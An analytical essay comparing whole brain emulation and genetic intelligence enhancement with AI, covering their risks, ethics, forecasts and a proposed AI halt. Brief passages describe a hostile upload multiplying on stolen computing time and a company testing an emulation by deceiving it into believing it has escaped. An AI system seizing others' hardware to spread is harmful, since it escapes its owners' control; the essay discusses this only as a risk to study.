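Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the risk probably depends on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. According to djbinder's figures, the world's AI chips could have run about 900 emulations at the end of 2025 and 2,000 at the end of 2026, and may be able to run 5,000 at the end of 2027. If scientists make the last necessary discovery about the brain when computers are plentiful, many more emulations could start work at once.

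Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More emulations would then exist at the start, which would presumably make it harder for any one of them to dominate.

Their other main concern is computer security. An emulation needs computing time to run. If owners can protect their machines, emulation looks comparatively safe. If computing time is easy to steal, a hostile upload could multiply on other people's hardware, and countries would have reason to fear one another's networks. Security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Openness would make emulation safer if computers are secure, but it might help attackers more if they are deeply insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research. Today the hardware gives some protection, because a thief would struggle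 to hide the use of 20,000 linked chips. The file that contains an upload would be easier to steal, and a rival government could run it on its own machines.

### Brain research that helps other kinds of AI

Trying to build an emulation could be dangerous even if the attempt failed. Bostrom expected the research to lead to "neuromorphic AI", which borrows some features of the brain without reproducing the whole, before anyone managed even a distorted emulation. He considered this an undesirable way to build AI because programmers could succeed without understanding what they had made. They would then have a powerful mind without a faithful copy of a person's values or a design they could explain.

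Salamon points out that emulation requires better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which would also speed up brain-like AI. Funding emulation because it is safer might therefore make the less safe technology arrive sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a similar argument about partial emulations, which could give AI developers useful methods long before a complete emulation existed.

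Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation research might not help AI research very much, according to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. An emulation copies a brain's structure, so its builders might never learn the general principles that AI developers want. djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

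This reply is more convincing for some parts of the research than for others. A map of a brain's wiring contains few general principles, but accurate update rules would explain how a brain learns so much from so little experience, which could be valuable to anyone designing an AI. An emulation can't learn without these rules, so the discovery that matters most to emulation may also be the one most likely to help AI designers.

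The danger has probably shrunk since 2014, because AI developers have made so much progress without copying the brain. But this progress has also produced what Bostrom feared, powerful systems that nobody fully understands.

### Abler people and more dangerous inventions

Salamon recounts Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Enhancement would add to the problem by increasing the number of people above that minimum.

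TsviBT favours enhancement overall, but *HIA and X-risk part 2* sets out the case against it. Greater intelligence would speed up work that depends on difficult ideas more than work that depends on money or public support. Some AI research requires huge data centres, which governments can find and regulate. Other research needs only an ordinary computer and a new theory, and smarter people would speed up this kind most. Regulation depends more on persuading the public and passing laws, so it might fall behind the research. Past a certain point, researchers might be able to evade the rules altogether, as people who pirate films often do.

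One commenter adds that intelligence without wisdom could be especially harmful. Another notes that millions of people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none work on the risks of AI, so intelligence may do little to improve judgement about what matters. TsviBT replies that this kind of judgement needs both high intelligence and other, poorly understood traits, and that people with those traits would still achieve more if they were cleverer. If he is right, enhancement would help a small group of careful people a great deal, but it would also help a much larger group of careless ones.

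His main defence is a "reversal test", based on an idea of Bostrom's. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest. He concludes that making people more intelligent would probably help. A critic can reject the first claim, because a slightly less intelligent humanity would take longer to invent dangerous machines and might use the time to prepare.

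TsviBT also argues that good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but performing an operation that helps takes a great deal of knowledge. If a technology could kill everyone at the first mistake, people couldn't learn to control it by trial and error, so they would have to think it through in advance. This is a strong reason to want more capable people working on safety, but a weaker reason to make everyone more capable, because one careless group could cause a disaster while the others were still thinking. Bostrom accepts that enhanced people would build superintelligent machines sooner, but thinks it better on balance for more competent people to manage the change.

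### Harm to uploads

The first uploads might suffer badly. Sandberg suggests assuming that any emulated system could have the same mental processes as the original, according to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*. On that assumption, researchers should give an emulated mouse virtual painkillers. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes further, comparing building conscious software to engineering infants with mental disabilities so that scientists can study them. He notes that the software would have no representative on any ethics committee.

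A failed human upload would create a lasting obligation to care for it. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry about emulation "patients" who need expensive computing, have no realistic chance of a cure and teach researchers nothing new. If it would be wrong to let a person in the same condition die, it might also be wrong to switch off the upload. At djbinder's prices, running each patient at human speed would cost about $350 million a year. Pausing the upload would cost far less, but it is unclear whether an indefinite pause is much better than death.

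Successful uploads would be vulnerable in other ways. Without legal rights, they could not stop an owner from editing or erasing them, and thieves could run pirated copies. Sandberg also asks whether an upload has a right to run at normal speed so it can keep up with the people it knows. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Bartlomiej Chomanski argues that competing institutions would protect emulated minds better than a single central one. Competition might protect an upload that could leave a bad host, but the host would control the hardware and could refuse to let it go.

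Safety testing may itself be unethical. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the combined brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure Emma is safe, the company makes her believe she has escaped and watches what she does. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It also tests her loyalty under betrayal and bereavement, and deletes many versions of her.

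Bradley and Saad argue that almost everyone would condemn treating a human this way, and that it wrongs Emma in at least ten ways, including by deceiving her, brainwashing her and making her suffer. The company can't easily claim self-defence, because Emma is dangerous only because it chose to create her. They want developers to delay creating such minds until these problems are solved, though they don't claim that safe and ethical development is impossible.

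Emma's ordeal lasts millions of subjective years. Nobody could now afford that, since ten million years of emulation would cost about $3.5 quadrillion at djbinder's prices. But the objection does not depend on the scale, because a single month of deception and induced grief would also be wrong. This is a serious difficulty for the argument from human values, because its defenders answer doubts about an upload's character by promising thorough testing, and such tests are harder to justify the more humanlike the upload is.

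Consent might help, and Hanson suggests that emulations could agree to the terms of their lives before they are created. A volunteer could accept in advance that operators would deceive and delete the copies. Emma could not have consented this way, because she has no single original. Even a willing volunteer might feel differently on waking up as the copy about to be deleted, and the company would have to decide whether that copy could withdraw consent.

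### Harm to children, and the eugenics objection

People who edit an embryo take risks on behalf of someone who can't agree to them. *[ACC] Should Gene Editing Technologies Be Used In Humans?* (2019) describes two 2018 studies suggesting that CRISPR edits might raise the risk of cancer by interfering with P53, a gene that helps protect cells against tumours. McConnell and Blasimme (2024) note that a change made at the start of embryonic life also passes to later generations. A mistake could therefore harm people born long afterwards.

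In *Experts debate*, the geneticist Francis Collins raises two objections to gene editing. The better one concerns the balance of benefit and risk. Preventing a fatal disease could justify some danger, but adding a few IQ points to a healthy child could justify very little. The first children would face the most danger because nobody would yet know the long-term effects. Collins also objects that future generations can't give consent, but nobody consents to the genes they inherit, so this can't by itself make editing worse than ordinary reproduction.

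The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* warns of a new era of eugenics, with worse inequality, discrimination and conflict. Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and in the twentieth century several governments sterilised people by force. Defenders of enhancement reply that parents would now choose freely. This difference is important, but free choices can still put pressure on others. If most children at a school were enhanced, other parents might feel they had to follow. People with disabilities might also meet less sympathy if others thought their parents could have prevented the disabilities.

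Inequality could also build up over generations. Nucleus projects that choosing among ten embryos would add about 7 IQ points. If families who could afford this did it for three generations and married one another, the third generation might score about 20 points higher than it otherwise would have. A hereditary group with that advantage could take a large share of the best jobs and political offices, even though its members would not be superintelligent. TsviBT thinks society has a strong interest in equal access once the expensive early stages are over, but by then the first families might already be a generation ahead.

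## When each route could arrive, and whether AI makes it moot

Most of these dangers depend on enhanced people or uploads arriving while humans are still the most capable minds on Earth. Current forecasts suggest that AI will surpass humans first, probably by decades.

### Older forecasts

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and counted computer networks, brain–computer interfaces and biological enhancement as possible routes alongside AI. He said a sign of failure would be hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Progress did not level off, and AI may still surpass human intelligence by 2030. Vinge thought enhancing humans was probably the easier route, but so far AI has advanced much faster.

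Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that a $1 million computer could first run a human emulation between 2019 and 2042 if simple firing neurons were detailed enough, and between 2033 and 2068 if the emulation had to model neurons' electrical behaviour in detail. Each range spans different assumptions about how fast computing would get cheaper. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if modelling electrical behaviour was enough.

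Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the other technologies that emulation needs. It can arrive only when the slowest of them is ready:

arrival date = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

Sandberg drew each date at random from a range he thought plausible and repeated this 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrived at all, it arrived by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. It arrived before 2040 in only 2.4%. The ranges were largely his own guesses, and he advised taking the results "with a great deal of salt". Using a different record of past computer prices moved the median date from 2064 to 2059, but raised the share of runs in which computers never became good enough from 20% to 51%.

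Hardware arrived last in 56% of the runs, but this may now be too pessimistic about hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo by djbinder, estimates that an emulation would need about 20,000 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost $600 million, which is within the $1 billion maximum budget Sandberg allowed. If the memo is right about how much detail an emulation needs, neuroscience is probably the main obstacle. Sandberg warned that a breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after a long period of no apparent progress.

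### Current forecasts for emulation

Schons thinks a well-tested emulation of a fruit fly or young zebrafish brain could exist in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Within his margins of error, the mouse emulation could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until the 2090s. The human emulation would be a generic brain rather than an upload of a particular person.

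The date for a human emulation depends on whether modellers can learn to infer what neurons do from dead tissue, which is untested. They would need this method because, according to Schons (2025) in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, recording a whole mouse brain reliably may not be possible until late this century, if ever. They would also need far more money. One human emulation could cost several times the roughly $8 billion that the guide estimates the world spent on basic neuroscience in the past ten years. Earlier large projects also give reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, produced useful tools and data but found several of its goals harder to reach than expected.

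The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish, and "a few decades" for a human. Its estimate is not independent of Schons's, because both come from a report that one of its researchers worked on with Schons. Forecasters with no stake in the field expect a longer wait. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the combined answer to *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) was November 2073 as of 2025, with a range from 2042 to 2207. The chance was 38% on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053*, a play-money market with very little trading.

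| Forecast by | Year | Prediction | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence by some route, 2005–2030 | Hardware keeps improving |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Human emulation possible before 2050 | Modelling neurons' electrical behaviour is enough |
| Sandberg | 2014 | Human emulation by 2064 in half of the successful runs | Emulation is possible, and large-scale scanning research starts within 30 years |
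| Metaculus | 2025 | Human emulation in 2073 | None stated |
| Schons | 2026 | Human emulation by the late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Small brains work first, and funding reaches tens of billions |
| Allen Institute | 2026 | Human emulation in a few decades | A data centre devoted to it, and unprecedented funding |

More money could bring these dates forward. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work*, a dialogue that includes Sandberg, discusses a proposed crash programme, which its organiser calls "huge if true". djbinder agrees that spending hundreds of billions of dollars, as on AI, would make a real difference, but doubts that anyone will spend that much before human-level AI exists. Even $1 billion would be hard to spend quickly, because laboratories would first have to hire and train people.

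### Genetics and AI compared

The dates for genetic enhancement depend mostly on how fast children grow up. A child whose parents chose the embryo in 2027 would turn 20 in about 2048 and might finish a doctorate in about 2055. Nucleus projects that the selection would add about 7 IQ points.

AI improves over months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open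 problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

Computers can do all of this work without a laboratory, and much of it is easy to check. It is weaker evidence about biology or diplomacy, so it doesn't show when AI will beat the best people in practically every field. But the child would have to overtake whatever AI had become by the 2050s, so genetics is very unlikely to produce the first superintelligence.

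Forecasters expect AI to come first. In mid-2026, Metaculus users expected the first general AI system in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036, and put the chance of mind uploading before AGI at 0.5%. They also expected a "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and a superintelligent one 28 months later, in early 2030, before their date for general AI. Different people answered each question, and the wording varied, so the exact months mean little. The expected order of AI and emulation is much less sensitive to these differences. The Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016) stood at 1% in 2025.

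### Why emulation would lag behind AI

Human-level AI could take over much of the research, but djbinder argues that emulation would still take at least about a year. An AI could trace neurons and design experiments almost instantly, but growing cells and soaking tissue in chemicals would still take time.

| Step | Time with human-level AI | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the update rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory neurons needs 1–3 months to mature |
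| Testing on a mouse | 2–4 months | Technicians must scan a brain, run the emulation and compare it with real behaviour |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes weeks, and then microscopes must image it all |

The steps have to happen mostly in order. A mouse emulation can't be a useful test until the update rules are roughly right, and it would be reckless to destroy a human brain before the method had worked on a mouse. The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. djbinder thinks 6 months might be possible with some overlap and almost no mistakes, but that longer than a year is more likely.

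Money can shorten only some of this, because buying more microscopes would speed up the scanning but not the chemical steps. Even with faster microscopes that engineers have yet to build, scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 of them, and scanning it in three months about 64,000.

A very capable AI might avoid the slow steps, for example by simulating the molecules in a synapse instead of growing neurons. With current methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but better algorithms could lower that cost. djbinder still expects at least one batch of real neurons to be needed as a check.

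A better scanner seems less likely. Brain scans of living people show details of about 100 micrometres, but identifying individual synapses requires about 15 nanometres, more than 6,000 times finer. X-rays can image preserved tissue without slicing it, but at present speeds imaging a human brain would take millions of years. djbinder admits not searching hard for alternatives, so the one-year lag is a reasonable estimate rather than a physical limit.

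The available time may be too short to produce an upload that anyone could trust. Faults in the update rules could take years of subjective time to become apparent, and a cautious team might also want to test the method on monkeys.

Metaculus users seem to expect a much longer delay. will_aldred (2024) asked them *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened*, and in late 2025 they put the probability at 1%. By mid-2026 it had risen to 4.5%, according to Metaculus, though fewer than 90 people had answered. If the site's dates of 2030 for general AI and 2073 for emulation were both right, the lag would be 43 years. The two views are compatible if AI could produce an emulation as fast as djbinder thinks, but the forecasters doubt that anyone will spend billions of dollars trying.

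### Halting AI to enhance humans first

Some people want human enhancement to come before superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligent AI. They suggest using the time to make people more intelligent, so that smarter researchers could work out how to build it safely. TsviBT and other advocates of reproductive genetics hope that embryo selection and editing could produce those researchers.

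A few thousand people somewhat more capable than today's best scientists might be enough for the plan, which doesn't require a weak superintelligence. But the halt would have to last until they could do the work. The table assumes that the halt begins in 2027 and has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and that genetically enhanced people start research at age 27.

| Route | Assumption | Work could start | Length of halt | Chance that the halt lasts |
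|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection with current scores | Parents choose embryos in 2027 | 2055 | 28 years | 24% |
| Repeated selection in the laboratory | Eggs grown from stem cells by 2035, then five years of selection | 2068 | 41 years | 12% |
| Editing many variants | Possible by 2055, following Visscher and colleagues | 2083 | 56 years | 6% |
| Emulation without human-level AI | Schons's dates | 2048–2098 | 21–71 years | 34% to 3% |
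| Emulation with human-level AI | djbinder's steps | 1–2 years after that AI | 1–2 years | 95% to 90% |

Emulation with help from AI is by far the fastest route, but it works only if AI reaches human level and stops there. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI development sooner because they think nobody could control what came next. A halt that early would rule out the AIs whose research would make emulation fast. Embryo selection is available now, but waiting 28 years would yield only about 7 IQ points per child. Stronger genetic methods would need a halt of 40 years or more.

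A 28-year halt would require both the United States and China to take part, since their companies build the leading models, and it would have to last through seven American presidential terms. Vinge expected competition to defeat any such ban. An AI ban would be harder to sustain than the bans on heritable gene editing, because countries would have to give up large economic and military advantages.

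Enforcing a halt could also hinder emulation. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A single emulation would need thousands of times that number, so inspectors would have to license a large data centre and make sure its owners never used it to train AI.

Emulation research might itself undermine the halt. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, because AI developers could use the partial results. One commenter mostly agrees but makes an exception for mapping the connections of whole brains, which they consider good for safety. The exception is plausible, since a wiring diagram would probably help AI developers less than the update rules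 would.

Even supporters of a halt disagree about whether to fund emulation now. One argument in favour is that trained researchers would then be ready when a halt began. djbinder tests this with a simple model. Suppose that emulation takes *T* months to develop during a halt, and that the halt has a constant risk *h* of collapsing each month. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the halt would have collapsed in exactly those months, and the chance of that is

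e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ))

The extra months make little difference if the halt is very stable, because emulation arrives in time without them, or if it is very fragile, because it collapses before emulation is ready even with them. djbinder estimates that $100 million spent now would shorten a 12-month wait by about 0.3 months. Even at the collapse risk where this helps most, it raises the chance of success by only 0.9 percentage points, and djbinder considers 0.3 points more realistic.

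The memo then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety, and a 10% chance that the world would agree to a halt if they were. If having emulations in time cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the $100 million would reduce that risk by about three in a million.

The two 10% figures are guesses, but the saving of 0.3 months is more open to challenge because it assumes that human-level AI would soon redo most of the earlier research. Under the kind of halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, there would be no such AI, so spending the $100 million early might save years. Schons thinks that is about what it would cost to emulate a fly or a zebrafish. But the halt would have to last for decades, which makes it much less likely to succeed.

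### What AI would leave for enhancement to do

Some people expect AI to deliver enhancement rather than compete with it. Clark (2025), in *Brain uploading by October 2028*, relays a forecast in which rapid AI progress soon moves uploading out of science fiction. Clark thinks such forecasts could be wrong by many months, but not by many years. Clark and djbinder disagree mainly about when human-level AI will exist. If it arrived in mid-2027, October 2028 would be about 15 months later, which fits the lag in the memo.

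AI could also help geneticists identify which variants affect intelligence and design more precise editing tools. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across "dozens of sequential dependencies". This doubt applies even more strongly to genetics, where one step is waiting for children to grow up.

By the time AI could build an upload in a year, it would be hard to find work for the upload. djbinder estimates that the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, making it about a million times more expensive. Prices would fall for both emulations and AI.

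Upgrading the upload wouldn't obviously close the gap, because engineers could put the same effort into improving AI. An enhanced upload could become the first superintelligence only if everyone refrained from improving AI in this way, which djbinder considers unlikely without a global halt.

That removes the economic reason for enhancement and most of the strategic one, but not the personal one. People might still want a better memory, a longer life, or to understand discoveries that AI systems had made, and a smarter machine couldn't do that understanding for them. djbinder deliberately leaves this longer future out of the estimate. In it, uploads might, for example, take part in a long deliberation about what humanity should do next.
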